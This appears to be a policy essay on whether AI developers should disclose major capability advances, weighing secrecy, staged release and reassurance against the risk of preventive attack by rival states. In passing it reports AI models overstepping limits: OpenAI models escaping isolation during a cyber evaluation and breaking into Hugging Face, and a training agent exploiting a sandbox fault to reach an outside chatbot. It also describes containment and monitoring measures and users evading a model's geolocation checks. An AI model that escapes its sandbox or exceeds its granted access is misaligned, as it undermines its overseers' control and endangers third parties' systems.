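Some of what an advanced model can do depends on secrecy in Green and Long's sense. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), a senior Anthropic researcher said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software, and it could write the code to exploit them. A government that collected those vulnerabilities could use each one only until somebody fixed it. But if AI doubles the speed of a developer's research, it will keep doing so after Beijing learns of it, so the usual military reason for secrecy is weaker.

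A state's alternatives also favour disclosure at present, because several American companies are close to the frontier. Axios reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. A state project with no competitor would have more to lose.

AI differs most from submarines in how a rival could respond. The rival could strengthen its networks, as China did after the Mythos announcement. It could also try to copy the system. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) is a debate about how the spread of technology affects Green and Long's theory. Or the rival could attack the developer before the next advance. An announcement meant to show that competing is hopeless might then persuade the rival that attacking is its only option.

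The benefits and risks of an AI announcement also fall on different people. A military reveals a capability to get something from its enemy, such as caution or a change in spending. An essay in War on the Rocks lists the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft among successful American uses of disclosure against the Soviet Union. A company that launches a model wants customers and investors, and usually asks nothing of a foreign government. Its announcement may frighten a rival government without gaining its own country any concession.

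Showing what a capability does while hiding how it works can ease the trade-off. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth in the 1980s, letting the Soviets see that the technology was real while feeding them false details about it. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly suggests that a navy could convince others of an anti-ship missile's range and accuracy while keeping the technical data secret.

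AI developers can do something similar without deceiving anyone. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Anyone with the training can check a proof without learning how Anthropic built the model, so it is far better evidence than a boast and gives competitors little technical help. But a defence ministry can learn almost nothing from it about what the model could do in a war.

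### Kreps's case for visible progress

Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues for openness in her chapter of a collection she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed or what they intend. States in this position tend to assume the worst and arm themselves, which frightens their rivals into doing the same. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Kreps points to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other.

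She would shorten this period by moving quickly and letting others watch. Governments that see steady progress can adjust their expectations gradually instead of discovering a large gap all at once. She also hopes AGI will help leaders avoid war by modelling how a crisis might escalate and how the other side would interpret a move.

Kreps assumes a "moderate level of transparency". Important governments and competing companies could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, while developers kept their training data and system designs private. Nobody would have to publish model weights or admit inspectors.

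Kreps's conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which she accepts may not hold. If only one country is open, it may lose its advantage, and China might decide that secrecy serves it better. The United States has not consistently met her standard either. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. Kreps also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If it comes much sooner, rivals will have fewer chances to form steady expectations. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, objects that a fast race makes companies and countries cut corners on safety, and the editors wonder whether competition would also make them less open.

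The theory of preventive war supports part of Kreps's case. It holds that gradual shifts in power are safer than sudden ones, and that hidden programmes give rivals a reason to attack on suspicion. But openness also removes doubts that might have kept a rival from attacking.

### Mueller's warning about overselling

Mueller, in the same collection, advises the country leading in AI not to overstate AGI's military potential to a rival that already feels insecure, because exaggerated claims can be as dangerous as a real capability. He doubts that the US government could do much to lower expectations, because companies and individuals seeking investment attract more attention and have a strong incentive to promote AGI.

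American leaders have not always tried to lower the stakes. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump presumably meant to encourage Americans, but the claim also signals to China that second place is worthless.

Impressive displays can mislead even experts. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked more powerful than American ones because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while the better American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. Looking more powerful than it is can help a navy intimidate its enemies, but an AI developer that wants its rivals to stay calm has reason to explain what its system cannot do.

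Playing down a real advance has drawbacks too. Mueller expects foreign governments to trust actions over words, and they can see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If an official called AGI unimportant, those governments would probably conclude that he was hiding something.

A developer can follow both Kreps's advice and Mueller's by publishing its test results without claiming that its AI will decide the next war. However, Mueller points out that openness about technology may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack.

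People who advise governments about AI face what Clark calls a "trap". Briefing leaders may raise the risk of an attack, but the alternative is to say little and hope that AI creates stability when it arrives. The risk extends beyond foreign leaders to Washington, where a briefing could encourage an attack to preserve an American monopoly on AGI, which *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* treats as the likelier motive.

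Keeping leaders uninformed would probably only postpone the problem. They would eventually learn of a real breakthrough, and might then have only weeks to think about questions they could have studied for years, such as whether AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence, which Fearon gives reasons to doubt. There is little evidence about how a briefing would affect them, and RAND's exercises do not show whether better information would have changed the participants' minds.

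### Powerful models kept inside the company

Developers already keep some of their strongest systems to themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using a model it called Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains experimental models it does not intend to release.

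By November the gap between internal and public models appeared much larger. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

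These employees were worried about accidents and loss of control, but an internal-only policy would also change what foreign governments can learn. When a company sells a model, a foreign analyst can often find a way to test it. If the company keeps the model internal, the analyst has to rely on rumours, occasional published results and the company's own statements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. Kreps worries about this situation, in which a rival knows that a much stronger model exists but not what it can do.

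In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. But some pointed out that companies need to earn money from their models and like to boast about them, and that insiders leak news of milestones.

Withholding a model can look responsible or threatening, depending on what the company does with it. Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview widely made its warnings more believable. But if a company withholds a model and keeps using it for AI research, its lead may grow while becoming harder for outsiders to see. A foreign government could reasonably see that as a bid for dominance, even if the company only wanted to protect the public.

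Private reporting is a partial solution. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers publish summaries of what their internal models can do and how staff use them, and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. A California law, SB 53, already requires companies to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

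Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some of this information could intensify the race. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal work, competitors might feel they had to do the same. A foreign government might take the same disclosure as evidence of an intelligence explosion. Giving the details only to American regulators would avoid this, but it would leave Beijing as uncertain as before, and perhaps more suspicious that the US government was involved.

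### When a secret comes out

The case for silence also depends on how long a secret would last. Delaney expects American AI projects will be too poorly secured to stop China from following their technical progress. Mills's report gives this some support. If a journalist can find more than two dozen people willing to talk about unreleased models, a foreign intelligence service can probably find at least one.

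An unreleased model's actions can also reveal its abilities. Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face to unreleased models. If a model had escaped from a test and broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have learned of the model's abilities from the break-in and might not have believed it was an accident.

A government that discovers a rival's secret advance may suspect that the rival hid it to prepare a surprise attack. The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest example between nuclear powers. The Soviet Union installed its missiles in secret while assuring Washington that it had no such plans, and President Kennedy stressed this deception when he announced the blockade. The United States had openly put missiles in Turkey, and although Moscow resented them, they did not bring the two countries to the edge of war. Geography and the balance of forces also differed between the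 two cases, so secrecy cannot fully explain the different outcomes.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that secrecy, combined with the possibly irreversible advantage of deploying AGI weapons first, creates a "digital first-strike" incentive.

Stolen information might also be too incomplete to act on. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI progress that would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might not be alarmed by a stolen report about a powerful new model. A government with partial evidence can also spy further before it considers anything riskier.

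### One breakthrough disclosed in four ways

Suppose a developer begins training a system in January that will be able to do most AI research on its own. The system works by June, and by December the developer is running it at many sites. The chance that an attack stops the advance, e in the worked example, falls over the year, say from 0.9 in January to 0.6 in June and 0.3 in December. In that example, the rival attacks if q(e − 0.1) > 0.2, where q is the probability it assigns to the jump being real. So it attacks if q is above 25% in January or above 40% in June. In December it does not attack even if it is certain the jump is real.

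| Case | What the rival learns | q in January | q in June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, gradual disclosure | Regular reports on progress from January | 20% | 35% | Waits |
| Sudden announcement | Nothing until the developer announces the working system in June | 15% | 60% | Attacks in June |
| Secrecy kept | Nothing all year | 15% | 15% | Waits |
| Secrecy broken | Nothing until its spies find the working system in June | 15% | 70% | Attacks in June |

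These beliefs are illustrative. The last is the highest because a government may trust its own spies more than a company's publicity, and because concealment suggests hostile intentions. Small differences would change the results. If the regular reports were alarming enough to raise q to 45% by June, gradual disclosure would also lead to an attack. If the developer kept its advance secret until December and then announced it, the rival would wait. And a rival that knew American companies were hiding powerful models might start the year with a q of 30%, in which case it would attack in January without learning anything new.

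The example also leaves out the main advantage Kreps sees in gradual disclosure. A rival that learns of the project in January has months to improve its own AI, protect its nuclear forces or negotiate, and any of these could reduce the eventual shift in power.

Discovered secrets have sometimes led to an attack and sometimes to other responses. Israel bombed Syria's hidden reactor, but the Soviet Union responded to the spy John Walker's information by changing its submarine force, and Stalin responded to his spies' reports on the atomic bomb by building one. The target's ability to retaliate seems to have mattered more than how the news came out. Gradual disclosure also has a mixed record. Inspectors reported on Iran's enrichment for years, and Israel and the United States still bombed its enrichment sites, while Anthropic's series of Mythos releases led to no known attack. The announcements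 of first nuclear tests also led to no known attack, but they concerned finished weapons.

The preference for gradual over sudden disclosure rests on bargaining theory and Kreps's reasoning, because no two cases differ only in how the news came out. The Cuban missile crisis is some evidence that, between nuclear powers, having a secret discovered is worse than disclosing it openly, but it is a single case. We can learn even less from secrets that lasted, because a rival that never found out never had to decide whether to attack. Perfect secrecy therefore looks safe in any such comparison, but a developer cannot know in advance that its secret will last.

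A developer that wants to disclose gradually also has to start early. If Anthropic and OpenAI already have models far beyond their public ones, as Mills's sources say, describing them fully now would be a sudden announcement. The companies could still release the information in stages, but a leak might reveal the rest before they finished.

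## What developers can do at the moment of release

A company that has decided to announce an advance still chooses the wording, the date, who can use the system first and which governments hear about it beforehand. Each choice could make a rival state more or less inclined to attack. The leading developers changed several of these practices in 2026, but they described the changes as protection against accidents and misuse, not as a way to calm rival states.

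### OpenAI's account of deterrence and perception

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper OpenAI published in February, argues that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond to an advance. In the paper's example of two countries, one leading in AI and one behind, a sudden shift in power gives the weaker side more reason to attack than a gradual one, as Powell also argues. The paper also describes "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. Much of the alarm over Claude Mythos was about a spike of this kind.

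The paper is less definite about the effects of perception. A government that knows little about its rival may fear the worst and attack, or may become complacent. Knowing more could reassure it or convince it that it would win a war. Pruet and colleagues call the question of when to reveal hidden capabilities "a difficult one" and do not answer it. They also suspect that uncertainty about AI has created a "false stability", in which governments do little because they cannot tell which forecasts to believe. A convincing announcement could end this stability.

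The paper says that AI companies are not responsible for international security but should give leaders the technical facts they need. It offers no advice on how to time a release or word its announcement. The 18 experts thanked for interviews all come from American institutions, so the paper is a poor guide to how Chinese officials would react.

### Who received Claude Mythos

When Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model to selected organisations instead of the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. They were meant to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to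 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and required each to meet its security standards first.

At least one foreign government, Britain's, tested the model. Its AI Security Institute had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, which adds that governments wanted independent verification. China had no such access, and Fortune (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models there.

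A staged release like this could reduce a rival's fears. It keeps the tool away from criminals, whose attacks a rival might blame on the American government. It also leads to fixes that protect the rival. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Chinese computers running the same software can install the fixes.

Until the fixes are ready, however, a group of mostly American companies knows about weaknesses that Chinese defenders don't know about. A Chinese analyst would ask whether American intelligence agencies know about them too, since Anthropic said it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. JPMorganChase, one of the partners, expects China to develop comparable technology. That would shorten this period of inequality, but Beijing would still be at a disadvantage until then.

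Restrictions can also fail. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes users there trying Fable 5, the more widely available version of Anthropic's next model, soon after its June launch. Fable's filters were harder to evade than its location checks. They detected questions about cybersecurity, biology and advanced AI development, and passed them to a weaker model. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use the model to speed up their own work. Filters that work therefore prevent rival developers from using distillation as a peaceful way to catch up.

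### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the handling of a model into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the details. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring and the model's own good behaviour. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, and outsiders also test the most capable models.

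OpenAI tightened these rules because its models accidentally escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites that incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, again over safety. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony from the chair of OpenAI's safety committee that the committee had formally requested model delays twice. The company did not give a rival's possible reaction as its reason in any of these cases.

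The reviews could still lower the risk that an escaped model breaks into a foreign ministry and that country's government blames Washington. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training exploited a fault in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. An agent in a foreign government's network could do a lot of damage in that time.

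Longer reviews have a diplomatic cost too, since they prolong the secrecy around internal models that may already worry a rival.

### Evaluation that a rival might believe

A rival has little reason to trust a company's praise of its own product. A test by someone else is more informative, particularly if the tester also reports failures. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the takeover would take a person 20 hours.

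The institute reported the limits just as clearly. The model failed to complete a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems rather than the industrial ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A defence ministry would probably find this kind of report more useful than a benchmark score.

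Britain is a close American ally, so Beijing might discount British findings. Beijing might trust private evaluators even less if they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the right to publish. These rules might satisfy an American regulator, but a Chinese official would still see that an American company had chosen the evaluators.

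Even a trusted evaluation would not always calm a rival. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a real capability jump at 60%, and that a strong test result would raise this to 90% while a weak one would lower it to 20%. The rival must then expect a strong result with probability 4/7, because its belief after the test must on average equal its belief before it (4/7 × 90% + 3/7 × 20% = 60%). In the worked example, a rival with a very effective means of attack strikes if it puts the chance above 25%, so only a weak result would prevent an attack. Evaluation helps most when the rival thinks the advance is more threatening than it is.

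Companies can also make a claim checkable without giving away a secret. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company did not invent the flaw afterwards. A foreign analyst has to wait for this evidence but can use it without trusting Anthropic or the British government.

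### Frequency, notice and timing

OpenAI's two-country example and the earlier model of preventive war both suggest that a rival should learn about progress in small steps. This helps only if the capability itself also develops gradually. If the company has already made the full advance, a foreign analyst can work that out by combining the separate disclosures. Each disclosure also helps competitors.

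Advance notice could prevent some of the surprise. If foreign officials heard about a system a few days early, they could ask what it does before their leaders saw the headlines. An American company would probably have to go through its own government, which might object to giving China any warning. The notice could also leak or give an attacker time to act.

Notifying only Washington is easier and more common, but it may make a launch look like a state project. In June the US government, concerned about cybersecurity, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview.

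A company can also avoid announcing a major advance during a military crisis, when leaders have little time to check what they hear. Anthropic either could not or did not wait with Mythos Preview. It announced the model more than five weeks after the war on Iran began, and five days after Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. The announcement listed Amazon's cloud business as a partner and named Iran among the states behind cyberattacks. The timing was poor, although there is no sign that Iran struck anything because of the announcement.

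Waiting would have delayed fixes for the flaws the model had found. A competitor might also announce first, and some crises last for months. A delay is probably worthwhile during a few days of acute danger, such as a naval confrontation near Taiwan, if the company can keep the news from leaking.

### Security and the fear of theft

A rival might tolerate a powerful system under American control but fear what would happen if terrorists or a hostile third country stole it. Strong security removes that reason to destroy the system. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview through cloud services and did not need copies of the model weights, so a thief who broke into one partner's network would not automatically obtain the model.

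Security slows a company's own researchers and makes it harder to share a system with foreign testers. It also hinders a rival government's spies, and a government that can neither steal a system nor find out what it does may think force is its only remaining option. A developer can reduce this risk by guarding the weights closely while publishing detailed test results, so that a rival can learn what the model does without stealing it.

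### Rewriting an announcement

The easiest thing for a developer to change is the wording of its announcement. The announcement below is invented, but it uses the AI Security Institute's real test results for Mythos Preview.

> Today we unveil the most dangerous hacking system ever built. It can seize an entire corporate network on its own, which no AI has done before, and it crushes 73% of expert challenges. Trusted American companies will get it first. It will give the United States and its allies a decisive lead that our adversaries cannot match.

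A calmer version could give the same facts:

> Our new model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any earlier model the UK's AI Security Institute has tested. It solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises. It was also the first model to take over a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders, and we do not know how the model would perform against a well-defended one. American companies that maintain widely used software will get access first and will publish fixes for everyone. We expect other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

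The second version still discloses the advance, including the most alarming result, but it explains that result's limits, in line with Mueller's advice against overselling. It also leaves out the reference to adversaries, which was not among the facts.

The last sentence probably matters most to a rival, which has reason to wait if the lead will end within a year. Writing about the same model, Anthropic said in April that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", but predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A company cannot honestly make the June prediction if it expects its lead to keep growing, and careful wording will do little to calm a rival that learns of that expectation.

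### Investors and customers

A boastful announcement would probably sell better. A company that needs billions of dollars for data centres has to persuade investors that its systems will be enormously powerful, and the same promise can frighten a foreign government. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS expects sceptics to call Anthropic's claims a publicity stunt and agrees that the claims would excite customers. But it says dismissing the warnings would be naïve, because the AI Security Institute confirmed much of what Anthropic had said.

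A company could let people outside its sales and fundraising teams review a major announcement and change its wording or date. OpenAI's safety committee can already delay a model. Reviewing how a foreign government might interpret the launch would add little to its work, though the company might resist if a competitor was about to launch. A modest public announcement won't reassure foreign governments if the company boasts to investors, because foreign analysts read share filings too. The company also cannot leave out a real risk that investors need to know about.

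### What a company cannot promise

A developer can say that its system is for defence, but it can't promise that its government will agree. Anthropic had little control over the US government's response to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though it had tested Fable's safeguards with the government and the AI Security Institute for weeks before the launch. On 12 June, a few days after the launch, the government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

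Anthropic believed the order concerned a way around Fable's safeguards. It called the evidence narrow and thought the government had misunderstood, but it obeyed. The order affected allies as well as rivals, and Fortune reported that Japan was considering turning to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. The government later lifted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" after official approval.

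If Washington can order a company to cut off foreigners' access to a model, Beijing has to assume that Washington could also demand the model for military use. The company might refuse, go to court or write limits into the model's specification, but a Chinese general could not count on any of these to prevent military use in a war. Even if Anthropic described Mythos accurately, shared it carefully and launched it in a quiet week, Chinese leaders would still have to judge what the American government intended to do with it.

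## What governments can do to lower the incentive to strike

A government can protect an AI developer and threaten to punish an attacker. It can also try to promise how it will use a new AI system, a promise the developer cannot make for it. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts these options into three strategies: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". A rival deciding whether to attack compares the likely results of attacking and of holding back. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, threats increase the harm the rival can expect to suffer for attacking, and reassurance makes holding back look better.

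The worked example shows roughly how much each strategy would have to achieve. In its most dangerous case, the rival puts the chance of a real capability jump at 60%, and an attack has a 90% chance of stopping the jump. On a scale where 1 is the value of everything in dispute, attacking is then worth 0.382 to the rival and waiting is worth 0.298.

| Strategy | What it changes | What would make the rival wait |
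|---|---|---|
| Protect | The chance that an attack works | A fall from 90% to below about 43% |
| Threaten | The losses an attacker expects | An extra expected punishment of more than about 0.08 |
| Reassure | The value of waiting | A belief that the developer's country is more than about 52% likely to leave the rival as well off as before |

Smaller improvements can also deter an attack when combined. If protection cut the attack's chance of success to 70%, and the rival expected an extra punishment of 0.02 and a 20% chance of restraint, it would slightly prefer waiting to attacking.

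### Protecting the developer

Mueller's defensive measures include shooting down missiles, hiding important sites, hardening buildings and software, and spreading work so widely that no single loss is crippling. The United States starts with an advantage because its AI industry is large and varied. But the weakest points may not be obvious, so he recommends that officials test the industry's defences by planning attacks as an adversary would.

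The government and the companies must pay for protection whether or not an attack comes. Extra security and duplicate facilities also slow research, and a country that wants to reach AGI first will be reluctant to accept the delay. Private companies may refuse to become less efficient if they don't believe in the threat. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can strike whatever remains exposed.

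Protection also deters poorly when an attack takes little effort and carries little risk for the attacker. A government will not risk a missile raid that has a 5% chance of success, but it may attempt a hundred cyber intrusions with the same odds. Against such attacks, protection helps mainly by limiting the damage.

Governments should do as much as they can to harden data centres before a developer announces a breakthrough. If a government announced a two-year hardening plan after the breakthrough was public, a rival would have a reason to attack before the work was finished.

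The "preempt" part of Mueller's first strategy means destroying a rival's weapons before it can use them. If the United States or China did this to the other, it could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy centred on resilience. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The proposal draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race is dangerous for the United States because it rests on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however AI progresses, and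 to leave leaders as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Leaders surprised by a foreign announcement would have less reason to gamble on a war if they were confident that their country could survive a period of inferiority. This strategy would therefore reduce America's temptation to attack as well as China's. Frelinger and Mueller also want to avoid disrupting American progress, but Mueller's earlier chapter suggests that serious protection would disrupt it to some degree. Some of the new countermeasures might also alarm China if they could be used to attack.

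### Threatening retaliation

Threatening to retaliate can be cheaper than protecting an AI project, because the United States and China already maintain large armed forces. The defender would have to punish the attacking country itself, since an attack would probably use missiles, hackers or agents rather than an invading army that the defender could destroy.

Mueller doubts that retaliation in kind would be enough to deter an attack. A country losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. The defender would have to threaten something the attacker valued more, and the attacker might doubt that the defender would carry out such a threat.

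Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem for very large attacks, since even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. Crippling the American AI industry by force would take a much larger attack than a few strikes with few casualties, so the existing arsenal probably discourages it. Smaller attacks are harder to deter because nobody would expect a nuclear response below some threshold. Neither side can be sure in advance where that threshold is.

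Governments can make smaller threats more believable by committing themselves publicly, so that backing down would be embarrassing. They can also draw a red line, specifying which acts they will punish and how. But an attacker can infer from a clear line which acts will go unpunished, and American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to enforce such threats in the past decade. The most extreme solution is to automate the response, which would remove doubts about whether leaders would follow through, but nobody could then stop a mistaken response.

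### Attributing covert attacks

A threat of punishment is weak if the attacker expects to remain anonymous. Suppose a rival would gain 10 from sabotage and lose 50 from punishment. The threat works only if the rival sees more than a 20% chance that the victim will identify and punish it. Doubling the punishment would lower that figure to 10%, but a victim unsure who attacked it will hesitate to punish very severely.

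Better methods of tracing attacks raise the attacker's risk without threatening anyone else. Mueller calls these capabilities "unequivocally desirable", though most of the chapter is about trade-offs. If a data centre failed after a major announcement, these methods could also prevent retaliation against an innocent country by providing good evidence that the cause was criminal or accidental.

Attribution is also a political problem, because other governments may want to see the evidence before they support a response, and showing it can reveal how the victim's intelligence services work. Mueller is somewhat reassured that an attack small enough to hide may also do limited damage. That is probably true of a single act of sabotage, but it is less clear for a long campaign in which each act looks like bad luck.

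### Reassurance and its conflicts with the other strategies

Governments can try to reduce the fear that would motivate an attack by reassuring their rivals. Mueller's examples include joint AI development by American and Chinese companies, openness that eases suspicion about American ambitions, and deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack. Even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure it a little, if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would be a moderating influence.

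The last of Mueller's examples contradicts his first strategy. A rival that can still destroy the leader's data centres has some influence over the leader's future behaviour, and protecting the data centres removes that influence. But making the American industry vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult, because the industry is large and has many duplicate parts. Its private owners would presumably object as well.

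Other combinations of strategies also conflict. Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but better armed. Forces that can retaliate effectively can often attack effectively too, so building them may frighten the government they are meant to deter. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without harming the others, such as spare capacity and better attribution.

Rewards also have a credibility problem, because the country offering them can stop providing them. They work best when the benefits continue for as long as both sides keep the agreement. Monthly shipments of advanced chips, for example, would give China more reason to keep an agreement than a single large delivery would.

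Michael Mazarr tries to combine the strategies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, with a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The plan reverses MAIM by having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Mazarr expects little of these promises alone, so he adds better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and a broad programme to protect society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Each country would also keep the ability to retaliate.

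His plan suits the future he expects, in which superintelligence arrives unevenly and through many small steps, so neither side ever faces a single moment of defeat. He considers a capability jump unlikely and argues that the plan has "shock absorbers" for one. But if one came, the promise not to attack would be both most needed and hardest to keep.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

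Patell and Guest give the most detailed account of reassurance. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival ("trampling"), even if it had a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that this would not be an undeserved favour to America's adversaries, because a war would be terrible for the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a war.

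A promise by the United States would face an extreme form of the commitment problem. The United States would make the promise while other countries could still punish it for breaking it, but would have to keep the promise when they perhaps could not. Penalties that look large today might also become trivial. A trillion-dollar fine would matter much less to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

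The other obstacle is that intentions change. A rival might believe the current president is sincere and still worry about the next one, or worry that great power would change the current one. No American official has held such an advantage, so past behaviour is a poor guide. Patell and Guest note that the standard theory of signalling assumes a state's intentions stay fixed, which makes promises look more reliable than they are.

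### Four kinds of costly signal

If a government wants others to believe what it says, it can do something costly. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the government incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
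| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some of the money back if it behaves as promised | A deposit that it loses by breaking the promise |

Sunk and installment costs are common in military affairs, where they can show that a country is determined to fight, but they are poor evidence of restraint. An aggressive government that expected to dominate the world would willingly pay them to avoid being attacked first, and it would gain more from the deception than a restrained government would from honesty. Once it had its advantage, the money already spent or owed would give it no reason to hold back.

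Tying hands does affect the later decision. Patell and Guest analyse it as a game between two states. State A will soon have a decisive advantage, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A can commit to a penalty, m, that it will incur if it exploits the advantage. State B sees this commitment and decides whether to attack. If B waits, A decides whether to exploit its advantage. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive government.

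If V is 100 and m is 60, an aggressive A still gains 40 by breaking its promise. To avoid being attacked, it would make the same commitment as a restrained A, so B learns nothing from the commitment. If m is 100 or more, even an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking the promise, and B can safely wait. In this version of the game, the commitment never reveals A's intentions, and it works only when m is large enough that those intentions don't matter to B.

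A penalty that large is hard to find. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other states would have little power over a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling as tyrants, but they doubt it would be enough.

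They are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as a deposit, because a material loss doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. But the deposit would still have to be worth more than domination.

### Guarantees that remove the option

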